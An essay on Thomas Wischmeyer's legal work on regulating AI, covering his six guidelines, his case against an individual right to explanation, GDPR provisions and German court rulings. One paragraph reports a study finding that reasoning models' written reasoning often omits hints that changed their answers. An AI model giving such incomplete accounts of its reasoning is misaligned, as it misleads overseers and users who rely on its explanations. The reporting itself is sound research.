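# Thomas Wischmeyer on the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence

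## Wischmeyer's work and his claim that law already regulates AI

Thomas Wischmeyer is a German scholar of public law who writes on the legal control of artificial intelligence (AI), on information security and on the constitution. Throughout his work on AI, he argues that AI has always been subject to law, because constitutional law, data protection law, anti-discrimination law and liability rules already apply to it, and that lawmakers have to find out where those rules fall short. He also argues that when a system is opaque, meaning that even experts cannot trace its individual outputs to understandable causes, competent authorities and courts can control it better than individuals with a right to an explanation.

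Wischmeyer, born in 1983, clerked at the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe in 2010 and took his doctorate at Freiburg in 2014 under Andreas Voßkuhle, then the court's president. He was a fellow at New York University in 2016 and 2017 and joined Bielefeld as an assistant professor in 2017, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* of February 2018. KrimDok's library record, *Wischmeyer, Thomas 1983-*, dates his Bielefeld chair for public law and the law of digitalisation to August 2020. He is now professor of public and administrative law at Humboldt University of Berlin and an associate researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute. There he studies how public administrations can make sound use of complex digital models and simulations, according to the institute's *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer*. AI is a fairly small part of his output. *Schriftenverzeichnis und Vorträge* (Wischmeyer, 2025) lists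 54 research articles, most on other subjects such as state secrecy, elections and information security.

### The legal background

German public law governs how the state's organs work, what they may do to people and by what procedure. It comprises constitutional law, based on the Basic Law of 1949, and administrative law, which covers bodies such as tax offices, police forces and social security agencies. Private law governs dealings among people and companies. The division matters for AI because a police force and a bank can buy much the same software but are subject to different rules for using it.

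The fundamental rights in the Basic Law bind the state directly. An authority may interfere with them only if a statute permits it and the interference is proportionate. These rights have a weaker effect between private parties. Courts consider them when interpreting contract or liability law, and the legislature may have to protect one private party from another, but someone refused a loan cannot normally sue the bank for breach of the Basic Law.

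German lawyers also distinguish individual rights from objective structures. An individual right (literally a "subjective right") is a claim that one person can enforce, such as the claim to learn what data a company holds about her. Objective structures are duties, procedures and supervisory bodies that exist whether or not anyone sues, such as licensing, inspections and record-keeping. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains both. It covers personal data held by companies and most authorities, and its Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes about a person without human involvement. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems as such and sets duties according to the risk of a system's use, followed only in 2024. It did not yet exist when Wischmeyer first wrote that law already regulated AI, so he meant general law, most of which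 was older than the technology.

### Six guidelines for intelligent systems

He made the claim in a 66-page article in the *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, a German public law journal. Wischmeyer (2018), in *Regulierung intelligenter Systeme*, treats whether to regulate AI as settled, because its use already falls under the constitution, anti-discrimination law, privacy law and product liability law. The open questions are how these rules apply and whether they need changing. Wischmeyer (2021), in *人工智能系统的规制*, the article's abridged Chinese translation, draws six guidelines from the constitution and existing statutes. They cover only the specialised learning systems of the time, not superintelligence. The guidelines can conflict, so the legislature has to balance them, striking a different balance for public and private users and for different fields. Developers and users of AI can also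 invoke the constitution against rules that burden them.

His first guideline is visibility, meaning that people should be able to recognise that an intelligent system is acting on them. Every technology carries value judgements that its designers made early on, but an intelligent system also adapts to each user, and most users do not notice. Wischmeyer mentions the "filter bubble", the writer Eli Pariser's name for the way personalised services narrow what a person sees. Someone who does not know that a system influenced a decision will not think of challenging it, and will struggle to prove anything if she does. She then has a right that she cannot use in practice, which is why Wischmeyer derives the demand for visibility from the rule of law.

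Wischmeyer next turns to the quality of AI systems. He cites Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay as a learning system that went wrong, and remarks that many products sold as AI in 2018 did not meet the technical minimum for the name. Poor data produce poor results, and a developer who doesn't understand cause and effect in a field may mistake a chance correlation for a predictive one. Even a good statistical model yields some false positives and false negatives. In his view, the state has a responsibility to guarantee adequate quality where fundamental rights are at stake, even if it builds none of the systems itself. It can set technical standards, raise the duty of care, shift liability or fund better technology, much as it does for medicines and nanotechnology, so long as the rules do not stifle useful products. He finds one such standard already in force in § 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code,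 which sets minimum requirements for the risk management software that tax offices use. In most other fields he finds no adequate standard for determining when a machine decision is faulty, and he considers such decisions harder to judge in law than human conduct.

Wischmeyer's guideline on discrimination starts from the concern that one widely used system applies the same bias to everybody, whereas prejudices vary among human decision-makers. The bias can come from unrepresentative data or from the system's designers, and sometimes the data contain a real correlation with sex or ethnic origin. Deleting the sensitive variable helps only a little. For example, a predictive policing system that holds no data on religion can still single out a district where most residents share the same faith. Martini (2017) similarly notes in *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* that a resident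 of Berlin's Neukölln district can face worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg. Wischmeyer asks developers and users to check training data and categories carefully. If a system lacks the individual data it would need to treat people fairly, he would have its operator stop using it or offer extra safeguards to those affected.

This conflicts awkwardly with the guideline on data protection and security. Wischmeyer thinks the law already regulates AI quite thoroughly in this area, because the EU's broad definition of personal data makes it hard for systems to fall outside the rules, and he expects the new legal problems to arise elsewhere. But data protection law limits the collection of the details a system would need to judge people as individuals rather than as members of a group, so collecting less data can protect privacy but make judgements cruder. He rejects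 mechanical limits on collection and wants the legislature to weigh the interests case by case, which is sensible but gives developers little guidance.

The fifth guideline asks that a system's use suit the task. In 2018 he rated intelligent systems as strong at fast prediction from large data sets and weak at interpreting or composing text, a weakness that large language models have since largely removed. His legal argument does not depend on it. The rule of law, he argues, does not entitle everyone to a fully individual decision, and much administration has always worked by formula. Police and security law is stricter, because there the state must justify an intervention with information about the particular person. Schematic procedures therefore need what he calls "diagnosis windows" (*Diagnosefenster*), openings through which the particular case can enter. German and EU law already contain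 several:

- Article 22(3) of the GDPR provides for human intervention and a chance to contest certain automated decisions.
- § 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act obliges authorities that use automated systems to consider relevant facts which a person puts forward and the system would miss; § 31a of Book X of the Social Code does the same for social security.
- § 155(4) of the Fiscal Code gives taxpayers a route from automated processing to an official.

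Wischmeyer sees little room for such systems in criminal trials, because a guilty verdict requires a careful reconstruction of what caused what, which a statistical correlation cannot provide.

The last of the six guidelines concerns liability. With conventional software, a lawyer can in principle trace a malfunction to whoever designed or used it. This is harder with a learning system, because its behaviour depends partly on data it received after its programmers had finished. Wischmeyer still begins with the people and companies who build and control the system, since its behaviour is in effect theirs. He treats legal personality for machines as a technical device that the legislature may use if it simplifies the allocation of liability, whatever philosophers conclude about machine consciousness. The legislature would then have to settle the new legal person's assets and insurance. The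 injured party mainly needs to know who pays, which may call for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and a substantial revision of the existing law.

He also considers the state's own use of AI to enforce the law. When humans enforce the law, many breaches go unpunished. If machines made enforcement cheap and complete, rules that had been tolerable under patchy enforcement might become impossible to live by. The legislature would then have to stop the automation, amend the rules or leave some room for "useful illegality" (*brauchbare Illegalität*).

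Wischmeyer's guidelines support his claim that law already regulates AI better in some areas than in others. The support is strongest for data protection and the diagnosis windows, where he can cite the provisions. For quality, he cites one rule about tax software and reports a gap nearly everywhere else. On liability, he expects that existing law may need rebuilding. "Already regulated" therefore means that legal duties apply to AI, and he does not claim that anyone can necessarily meet or enforce them.

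### How other lawyers treated the claim field by field

Two years later Wischmeyer extended the inventory with Timo Rademacher, a public lawyer then at Hannover. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Wischmeyer and Rademacher, 2020) collects sixteen chapters by German-speaking and other European scholars, on the premise that AI regulation concerns every lawyer and is not a specialised sub-discipline. After an introduction, five chapters cover issues common to most AI systems: data protection, autonomy, transparency, discrimination and legal personality. The other ten cover particular fields, including social media, policing, financial markets, tax, healthcare and competition law. Brigante (2021) reviewed the book chapter by chapter in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, quoting at length. He writes that regulation can no longer wait and that much about the subject remains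 to be explored.

Alexander Tischbirek's chapter on discrimination gives the editors' premise its best support, but also shows its limits. He traces discriminatory AI to flawed data collection, flawed aggregation of data and a failure to respond to legal norms. As Brigante reports, Tischbirek finds anti-discrimination law far from powerless, because courts had come to recognise indirect discrimination before the technology arrived. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, so a claimant need not show that the machine used a forbidden characteristic. She does need evidence of the group's disadvantage, usually statistics, so the law's effect depends on knowledge that lawyers do not produce themselves.

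Jan-Erik Schirmer goes further than Wischmeyer on legal personality. Wischmeyer leaves the choice to the legislature and keeps looking for the people behind the machine, while Schirmer proposes *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, a partial legal status that already exists in German civil law. Intelligent agents would count as legal subjects only so far as their function as sophisticated servants requires. He expects this to fill most gaps in responsibility without the side effects of full personhood. The proposal illustrates the book's premise because it draws on existing doctrine, but Wischmeyer's worry about where such a subject's assets would come from applies to any version in which the machine itself must pay.

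Yoan Hermstrüwer, who writes on administrative decisions under uncertainty, is less comfortable with existing law. An authority must investigate the facts of a case, and he doubts that predictions from statistical regularities can easily meet that requirement. He also notes that little is known about how well learning algorithms perform compared with human judgement. That matters for Wischmeyer, who often likens opaque machines to opaque human officials, because a court cannot tell from the comparison which of them errs more. Hermstrüwer wants authorities to supervise the training of a system and to build basic legal constraints into its objective function, the quantity the system learns to optimise.

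Rademacher's own chapter, on policing, makes much the same point as Wischmeyer's remark on useful illegality. He argues that legislators should consider using the technology if it works well enough, and must then decide where society wishes to preserve a freedom to disobey. Jakob Schemmel's chapter on financial markets contrasts more sharply with Wischmeyer's view. Schemmel insists on "rudimentary explanation at the very least", despite the technical limits on reconstructing automated decisions, because supervisors depend on being able to assess how market participants behave. The two positions are compatible, since Wischmeyer objects to explanation as an individual's right and Schemmel is writing about the supervision of markets. They do show, however, that strengthening the authorities will not remove the need for explanations.

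### Whether AI needed new law

Wischmeyer's article joined an existing debate. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, had written on algorithms in the same journal in 2017. Martini cites him as criticising the reliance on individual consent in data protection and faulting Article 22 of the GDPR for leaving out systems that only assist a human decision-maker. In his introduction to the 2020 volume, Hoffmann-Riem stressed governments' responsibility and, in Brigante's summary, favoured hybrid regulation involving private actors.

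Mario Martini, of the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer, worked on a project on algorithm control funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice. He started from the dangers of concentrated power over markets and opinion, opacity, and discrimination. He argued that consumers cannot avert these dangers by being vigilant, because people value privacy but still click through pages of consent forms. He therefore wanted data protection to serve more as protection of a collective good. He ordered his remedies by time, starting with preventive rules, followed by controls during a system's use and self-regulation, and ending with remedies after the event. One preventive rule was a duty to label the use of algorithms, especially learning ones, in areas sensitive for personality rights. He wanted this duty to go beyond the GDPR's duty to inform people, which covered only automated decision-making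 in the narrow sense.

Martini and Wischmeyer agree on a good deal. Martini's label would put Wischmeyer's visibility guideline into practice, and both doubt that individuals can protect themselves. But Martini starts by looking for dangers and proposes instruments against them, while Wischmeyer starts by asking what existing law requires. Wischmeyer's approach is practical because courts and authorities can enforce existing duties without waiting for parliament. Its risk is that a long list of applicable laws can make a field look better regulated than it is.

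The Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, favoured new, graduated rules in its October 2019 report. It sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by potential for harm, with no special measures at the bottom and a ban at the top. Wischmeyer also wanted closer scrutiny of systems with greater social importance, but he proposed no comparable scale of risk classes.

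As ethics codes for AI multiplied, Wischmeyer and Eva Herzog published a short article on the subject in 2019, "Digitale Ethik in der Demokratie" ("Digital Ethics in Democracy"), in the *JuristenZeitung*. In his earlier article on intelligent systems, Wischmeyer had classed developers' codes of conduct as a form of self-monitoring that was useful but insufficient without control by state bodies.

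Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2020), another public lawyer, challenges Wischmeyer's starting point most plainly. She asks first when the state should regulate at all, since many areas of life go unregulated and algorithmic systems may be among them. Wischmeyer treats that question as already answered. Part of the disagreement is about what "regulation" means. If it means any binding law that applies, he is right, because no bank or tax office escapes the GDPR or liability law by using a learning system. If it means rules designed for the particular risks of AI, the need for them has to be shown field by field, and his own findings on quality and liability support that need better than his general claim does. Hoffmann-Riem (2024), in *Zur Reaktion des Rechts auf die digitale Transformation*, considered regulation in this narrower sense necessary and used the AI Act as his illustration.

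An authority cannot enforce either kind of rule, whether a ban on discrimination or a quality standard, if it cannot find out how a system decides. Wischmeyer concedes that strict liability compensates the victim but does not solve this problem. He devotes the second half of the 2018 article to the problem of finding out how systems decide.

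## His case against an individual right to explanation

Wischmeyer develops his answer in "Artificial Intelligence and Transparency: Opening the Black Box", his chapter in the 2020 volume he edited with Rademacher. Many people wanted to solve the problem with a right to explanation, a legal claim that would let a person require the operator of an automated system to tell her why the system reached a decision about her. In the English abstract of his 2018 article, Wischmeyer says that such a right, "as conceived by its proponents", is neither feasible nor desirable. The qualification matters because he proposes a narrower right to explanation at the end of the 2020 chapter.

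### What is opaque in a learning system

Wischmeyer thinks that people exaggerate the opacity of AI. Most citizens and officials cannot read computer code, and even specialists may not fully understand every method in a large system. But the general methods of machine learning are well known, and in his view better known than the workings of financial markets or environmental change. An audit team can check the code, reconstruct the algorithm, study the training process, examine the data and test the system with dummy cases. In his example, the reinsurer Munich Re and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence audited a start-up's system for detecting fraudulent online payments, and the start-up then obtained insurance.

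The difficulty is in tracing single outputs, and it varies with the method. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether an applicant has ever missed a payment, so anyone who has the finished tree can follow a case down its branches. A neural network computes a probability from a large number of weighted variables. An expert can in theory write out the formula and recalculate the result, but can't restate the formula as the kind of if-then sentence people reason in. Wischmeyer takes this point from the American researcher Jenna Burrell, who described a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and human styles of interpretation.

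Wischmeyer is less worried about the volume of data, since conventional programs also process more than anyone can follow and auditors can automate part of their checks. Systems that keep learning while in use worry him more. They adjust their weights in response to feedback, so the same application may be approved in March and rejected in May, and an explanation holds only for the moment of the decision. He concludes that operators should have to keep records of what their systems do.

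### Why human decisions are opaque too

Courts and authorities have always had to control decision-makers whose minds nobody can inspect. An official may not know why she decided as she did, and a committee's decision may have no single motive. Wischmeyer borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's description of modern society as a "symphony of opacity". He points to criminal proceedings, where a defendant can't see how the judges reached their view, yet the constitutional state has not collapsed. The law deals with this opacity by requiring officials to justify their decisions and letting other bodies check them. It does not require a complete account of how each decision came about.

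He later put limits on the comparison. In his chapter for *Digitale Disruption und Recht* (Eifert, 2020), a volume in honour of Hoffmann-Riem, he concedes that people can question an official and assume that she thinks roughly as they do, which they cannot assume of a machine. He considers this a difference of degree in practice. An official can put only part of her judgement into words, and she can lie. If she is prejudiced, questions about one file will rarely expose it, and someone has to compare many of her decisions, as auditors do when they look for bias in software.

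This is a good argument against demanding a complete explanation only from machines, but it doesn't show that a machine deserves the trust people place in officials. Wischmeyer accepts that people hold machines to a higher standard. He even sees an opportunity in this, because developers can shape a system's behaviour more precisely than any employer can shape an official's.

### Transparency, causal explanation and reasons

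Much of the argument depends on keeping apart three things that the debate tends to mix up. Suppose a town refuses someone a building permit:

- *Transparency* is access to information about the decision and the decision-maker, such as the file and the town's internal guidelines.
- A *causal explanation* identifies what brought the decision about. It might include the official's dislike of flat roofs.
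- *Reasons* are the facts and legal rules that justify the refusal, for instance that the house would stand too close to the road.

An applicant who is refused a building permit can get information, an explanation or a justification without getting the others. The file may not show what caused the refusal, and an official's dislike of the roof would explain the refusal without justifying it. A court reviewing the decision looks mainly at the reasons given. Wischmeyer writes that the psychological and biological causes of a decision have no place in its legal justification, and that stated reasons do not prove the decision was lawful but are the starting point for disputing whether it was. An authority's duty to give reasons has therefore never given applicants a right to a causal explanation.

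The same distinction applies to software. Publishing the source code provides transparency but may explain nothing to the person concerned. Tools for "explainable AI" are meant to find the causes of a decision. That person cannot learn from either the code or the tools whether the decision was legally correct.

### What the GDPR entitles a person to know

Some scholars, among them Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, argued that the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. Wischmeyer finds the textual basis for this weak. Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the safeguards in its third paragraph do not include an explanation of the individual decision. Such an explanation appears only as one example of a safeguard in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The legislators discussed a right to explanation but left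 it out of the articles.

Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about "the logic involved" in such decisions. Wischmeyer takes this to mean a general description of the system, because Articles 13 and 14 require companies to supply the same information before there is a particular decision to explain, and he sees no sign that Article 15 was meant to go further. Like Hoffmann-Riem, he objects that these rules leave out systems that only assist a human. He would extend transparency law to every system that handles personal data and contributes to a decision.

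German case law supported the same conclusion. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled on credit scoring under the data protection act then in force. It held that the operator had to explain only briefly and in the abstract how a high score relates to the chance of getting credit, and did not have to give details of the individual case or the scoring system. Wischmeyer expected little to change under the GDPR, and he knew of no court that had ordered an operator to disclose its raw data or code.

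But he did not approve of the ruling, which gave the scoring company's secrets almost absolute protection. He considered that justified only if a low score has limited practical consequences for the person. His narrow reading of the GDPR was therefore a description of the law, and he wanted more disclosure than it required. He also thought that the EU's Court of Justice might one day derive a right to explanation from the GDPR, much as it had created the "right to be forgotten" with little support in the text. The Court of Justice did later read Article 15 more generously. His main objection still applies under that reading, because it concerns whether the right would benefit the people who hold it.

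### Accuracy against intelligibility

A causal explanation is appealing because someone who knows which factors led to her classification can correct a mistake, change her behaviour or dispute the result. When Wischmeyer wrote the chapter, no tool could reliably identify those factors in a deep neural network. He therefore asks what would happen if a tool could list every factor in order of its statistical weight.

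The list might have thousands of interacting entries, since people use AI to consider more factors than a human could. It would then be as useless to a layperson as the code. The operator could cut it to the top five factors so that a layperson could understand it, but the shorter list would leave out combinations of minor factors that may have changed the decision. Making an explanation of a complex system easier to understand therefore makes it less accurate. Wischmeyer discusses several methods that try to strike a better balance, including LIME, which uses a much simpler model to imitate how the complex one behaves in cases close to the one being explained. He thinks such methods help experts and can improve the trade-off but can't eliminate it.

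Language models have since made readable explanations easy to get, but these explanations may not be accurate. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and exam questions differ from practical decisions such as loan applications, but the result supports Wischmeyer's suspicion of explanations that merely sound complete.

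### A refused loan

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way around the problem in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, and the operator need not describe the inside of the system. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale had similarly suggested that consumers should be able to make hypothetical changes to their credit history and see the effect on their credit score.

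For example, suppose a woman earns €2,400 a month and applies for a loan. The bank's record shows that she has debts of €9,000, and its system refuses her. The bank writes that she would have got the loan with an income of €2,750 or with debts of €5,500. This explanation is useful to her. If she really owes only €5,000, she knows that the bank's record is wrong and that she was refused because of the error. If the record is right, she knows that paying off €3,500 would have been enough.

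She still does not know how the system works. Perhaps it subtracts a tenth of an applicant's debts from her monthly income and approves anyone who reaches 1,850. She scores 1,500, and either change would raise her score to 1,850. But another system might use the same formula and require 1,850 in her district but only 1,500 elsewhere. The bank could then send her the same letter, even though someone with identical finances in another district would get the loan. If most people in her district belong to an ethnic minority, this second system may well discriminate indirectly, and she has no way of telling.

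Another counterfactual about her address would reveal the difference, if the bank chose to include it. Even then, she would know about only one case, not the approval rates of whole groups. Wachter and her co-authors accept that counterfactuals do not provide the statistics needed to judge fairness or racial bias.

Wischmeyer finds counterfactual explanations attractive, since everyday explanations also pick out the fact that made the difference. But the trade-off returns when the system is more complex. With hundreds of variables, the woman would need many counterfactuals to get a fair picture, and some would concern things she cannot change, such as her age. If the system keeps learning, paying off €3,500 may no longer be enough when she applies again. He suspects that counterfactuals mainly benefit operators, who can provide information without giving anyone deep access to their systems.

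### Trade secrets and gaming

Wischmeyer considers secrecy a bigger obstacle to individual access than the technical opacity of AI systems. A company may have invested heavily in its model, and recital 63 of the GDPR expressly recognises trade secrets and intellectual property as limits on access. Training data may also contain other people's personal details. A public authority has to justify keeping its system secret, but the state has to justify making a private company disclose information about its own.

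People can also game a system once they know how it works. If a tax office announced that its software ignored travel expenses below €2,000, many people would claim just under that amount. For this reason § 88(5) of the Fiscal Code also keeps details of the tax offices' software secret where publication could endanger equal and lawful taxation. In *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, Larsson and Heintz (2020) mention similar incentives in other areas, from Twitter's trending topics to security and the distribution of welfare.

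Wischmeyer accepts both concerns but rejects blanket exceptions, and he criticises the Fiscal Code's rule as too strict because it prevents external review. He would rather give different people different levels of access, delay some disclosures, or let trusted intermediaries examine the system. A court can examine sensitive material in private (*in camera*). If no compromise protects both interests, he sees a strong reason not to use the system in that setting. He cites the police in North Rhine-Westphalia, who built their predictive policing system with decision trees instead of neural networks.

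The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against giving every individual full access than against control. A bank that explained its model to thousands of rejected applicants couldn't expect the details to stay secret, but it can disclose them to one supervisory authority whose staff have a duty of confidentiality.

### The instruments he prefers

Across the three texts, Wischmeyer proposes instruments that deliberately overlap, so that one can make up for gaps in another. The table lists them.

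| Instrument | Who receives something | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The public and the people a system decides about | Notice that a system is in use, and to what extent |
| Information duties | The person concerned | As far as she needs it to seek review: the system's data basis, decision logic, quality standards and comparison groups, and its inferences about her |
| Access rights | People concerned, researchers and other citizens | Material for assessing a system or preparing a complaint, mainly through broader freedom of information laws |
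| Reports to authorities | Supervisory authorities | Accounts of a system's use that the operator must supply unasked |
| Audits | Operators and authorities, sometimes at the request of a person concerned | Test results on general performance, faults and hidden discrimination |
| Expert supervisors | Specialised authorities | Power to investigate, and technical interfaces through which to examine the system |
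| Trained courts | Judges, and the claimant or her expert during the case | The data, algorithms and training procedures they need to review the decision, with protection for secrets |

The information duties contain his own, narrower version of a right to explanation. Wischmeyer says that its content depends on the individual case and on what review requires, and that the operator need not list every cause or counterfactual. He deals with the trade-off by noting that stated reasons have always had two kinds of reader, and no single text has to satisfy both. The citizen must be able to see that a decision binds her and that she can accept or challenge it, and she can ask a lawyer about details she can't follow. The court or higher authority needs a much fuller account, which may be as complicated as the matter requires.

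In the loan example, the woman would learn that a system had assessed her, what data it used, and which group it compared her with. If she complained, an authority with the necessary training and legal powers could test the bank's approvals by district and find the double threshold that her letter concealed.

The weak point in Wischmeyer's division of labour is the expertise of the courts and authorities. He admits that they had hardly any experience with complex AI systems in 2020, and he calls building up their expertise indispensable to any serious transparency policy. Until that happens, his approach sends citizens to institutions that may understand the system little better than the citizens do.

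### Illusions of control and the case for the right

In 2018 the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a different argument against the ideal of transparency, that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it or being able to hold anyone responsible. Larsson and Heintz summarise them as wanting people to look across systems instead of inside them, at how software and humans work together. Wischmeyer agrees with much of this. Some critics conclude that transparency rules create only an illusion of control, but he replies in Eifert's volume that this is true only if regulation stops at transparency. He argues that information can lead to real control when it is combined with competent authorities and courts.

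That is convincing as a design, but legislators may well adopt only a labelling duty, because it costs them far less than a specialised authority. Larsson and Heintz cite Matthew Crain's study of American data brokers, which found that the industry's structure hindered transparency and that transparency might at worst produce "an illusion of reform".

Defenders of the individual right can cite the same worry. If supervisors lack staff or interest, a person without an enforceable claim must wait for someone else to take up her case. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* adds an argument from fairness, listing the right to an explanation, along with due process and human oversight, among the minimum requirements of a fair procedure. On this view, the bank owes the woman an explanation because it made a decision about her, whether or not her complaint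 improves the system.

Wischmeyer is closer to this view than his abstract suggests. He values reasons partly because they show that the state wants to persuade citizens, not just command them, and he says that a right to explanation would have some use but be insufficient by itself. His argument is stronger on discrimination and poor quality, which one person can seldom detect from her own case, but his opponents' is stronger on mistakes about the individual. Auditors may find a system accurate on average without noticing that it has counted somebody else's debt against one woman. She would spot the mistake at once if the bank told her what information it had used.

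## When public authorities may use AI they cannot fully explain

Under § 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a German authority must state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision in an individual case, whereas a bank can often turn a customer down with little explanation. An authority that relies on an opaque system may be unable to state those grounds. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitektur*, his chapter in Eifert's volume, Wischmeyer (2020) thinks the authority may still use the system as long as the system only establishes facts. He is more cautious about using machines for legal reasoning.

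### What stated reasons are for

German lawyers distinguish how an authority makes a decision (*Herstellung*) from how it presents and justifies it (*Darstellung*). Luhmann made the distinction popular in the 1960s, when offices were installing their first computers. The written reasons belong to *Darstellung* and, as with the refused building permit, need not reveal why the official actually made the decision.

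In Wischmeyer's account, giving reasons still serves several purposes. It commits the state to finding the right answer by exchanging arguments. It also ties officials to the statute, because most statutes leave some room for interpretation and having to write out an argument reminds officials to use recognised legal methods. Finally, it helps the person concerned judge whether a challenge is worthwhile and gives a court something to review. Reasons that only make a result look justified are not enough. Wischmeyer calls them "façade legitimation", a term he takes from the legal philosopher Alf Ross.

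Section 35a of the same Act allows fully automated decisions if a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion. The ones Wischmeyer knew of in 2020, in taxation and vehicle registration, used conventional rule-based software. Authorities used learning systems earlier in the decision process, for instance in predictive policing and video surveillance. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees had AI evaluate transcripts of asylum interviews and passed the findings to security agencies. Wischmeyer doesn't think having a human sign the decision removes the problem. The person signing still has to work the machine's finding into the reasons for the decision, and people tend to go along with a computer's suggestion, so the system may in practice make the decision even if its official role is to assist.

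### A machine that looks for lies

Wischmeyer's example is iBorderCtrl, a border control system that the European Commission helped to fund and that several member states were testing when he wrote. An avatar questions travellers from outside the EU and films their answers. Software then searches their faces and statements for patterns typical of deception. The designers did not intend the system to turn anyone away without human supervision.

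Wischmeyer imagines a statute that allows border guards to refuse entry to a traveller who tries to deceive them. If a guard refuses someone because an AI system reported a deception, and nobody can say which features of her face or answers led to the report, the written reasons give a conclusion without the evidence for it. The traveller can do little except insist that she told the truth. Legal reasons normally don't need a causal explanation, but here the system determines whether a condition of the statute is met, so the legal reasons are incomplete without an explanation of its result.

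The authority can still name the factors that typically count, describe how the system is built, or hand over enough data for a full audit. This information helps with system-level review, which checks how reliably a system decides in general. But the traveller wants case-level review, which checks how the decision in her case was made.

Wischmeyer grants that a human guard, like any official, has an advantage over a machine, since she could at least answer questions and would share the traveller's basic logic. But he asks what a complete account of the guard's suspicion would look like. She may only have noticed a pause or disliked a tone of voice. Officials also use breathalysers they could not explain, trusting that somebody else has tested the device.

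Wischmeyer concludes that traceability in each case has always been a guiding ideal, or "regulative idea", more than a strict rule. He thinks the law should press developers to come as close to it as they can. Where they fall short, he proposes a new structure of reason-giving, in which the transparency duties, expert authorities and trained courts described earlier would together take over the functions of stated reasons. He also calls for more precise statutes, citing the public lawyer Hanno Kube's view that the more opaque the procedure, the more clearly the decision must follow from the statute. He admits that none of these measures makes the individual case traceable.

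Wischmeyer's own example, iBorderCtrl, is a bigger problem for his argument than he acknowledges. System-level review needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Engineers can test a breathalyser against a known quantity of alcohol, but nobody knows which travellers at a real border lied, and volunteers whom researchers tell to lie have little to lose. An authority could publish a low error rate for iBorderCtrl without knowing how often it is wrong at the border. Wischmeyer doubts that stable patterns of deception exist across cultures, but he treats this as a question of discrimination and sets it aside.

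### The Saarland speed cameras

The constitutional court of the German state of Saarland took a stricter view of traceability on 5 July 2019. The case concerned speed cameras that the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute, had tested and approved as generally reliable. The cameras deleted some raw data after calculating a speed, so a driver's expert could not check the calculation. The court held that people must be able to examine and question the factual basis of a conviction, however small the penalty. It said that the state would treat people as objects if it merely assured them that everything was in order, and that they must in principle be able to have the technical process checked independently of the state.

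These cameras contained no learning system, and the gap in the explanation came from missing data. Wischmeyer says this makes no real difference for his purposes, but it does affect how hard the judgment is to obey. A camera manufacturer can comply by storing more data, whereas the operator of a neural network can store everything and still be unable to explain a particular result.

Wischmeyer thinks the court was too hasty in turning a guiding ideal into a rule. It relied on a Federal Constitutional Court ruling about voting machines, which required that the public be able to check every essential step of an election. Wischmeyer calls that ruling far-sighted, but he sees little reason to derive a standard for all official use of computers from it, because elections are an exceptionally sensitive state function.

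He finds a closer parallel in rules that treat cases by type. Tax and social law often use flat rates or general assumptions, which spare the authority a full investigation of each person's circumstances. People then have to put up with being treated partly as members of a group. The constitution allows this within limits. The legislature must take responsibility for it, and has less room where fundamental rights are particularly at stake, so less in criminal law than in social law. Wischmeyer wants a similar approach to opaque systems, with the legislature deciding for each field whether a test of the system is enough. An authority considering a particular system would weigh three things:

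- how far the missing explanation harms people's legal position, including through unintended side effects;
- what the system achieves for individuals and for the public;
- how far the new structure of reason-giving can make up for the missing explanation and keep the system under control.

The parallel is imperfect because anyone can read a flat rate in the statute and argue that it is unfair, while the generalisations inside a neural network are hidden even from the parliament that approved its use. Wischmeyer himself says that clear standards for the legislature's choice are still missing. He could do without intelligent video surveillance, but he thinks that leaving AI entirely to private companies would be a surrender. He also notes that the more unexplained answers a society relies on, the harder it becomes to foresee how its systems will affect each other, a problem the American lawyer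 Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt".

### What the Federal Constitutional Court held

The dispute reached the Federal Constitutional Court through a speeding case. A local court in Lower Saxony had fined a driver €105 for going 22 km/h too fast, based on a reading from a Leivtec XV3 speed-measuring device. He objected that the device did not keep raw data, and argued that a fair trial required the authorities to use only devices that did. On 20 June 2023 a chamber of the Constitutional Court refused to hear his complaint because he had not argued it adequately.

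The chamber's reasons largely repeat a decision of November 2020. Courts may rely on a standardised measuring method, which usually means a type of device that PTB has approved, as long as they deduct a margin for error. They need to examine a measurement more closely only if there are concrete signs of a fault. To find such signs, a driver may ask for relevant information that the authority holds outside the case file. But this driver wanted the state to keep or create evidence it did not have. In the chamber's view, he had not shown that the right to a fair trial requires this, and nearly all the higher courts had said that it does not.

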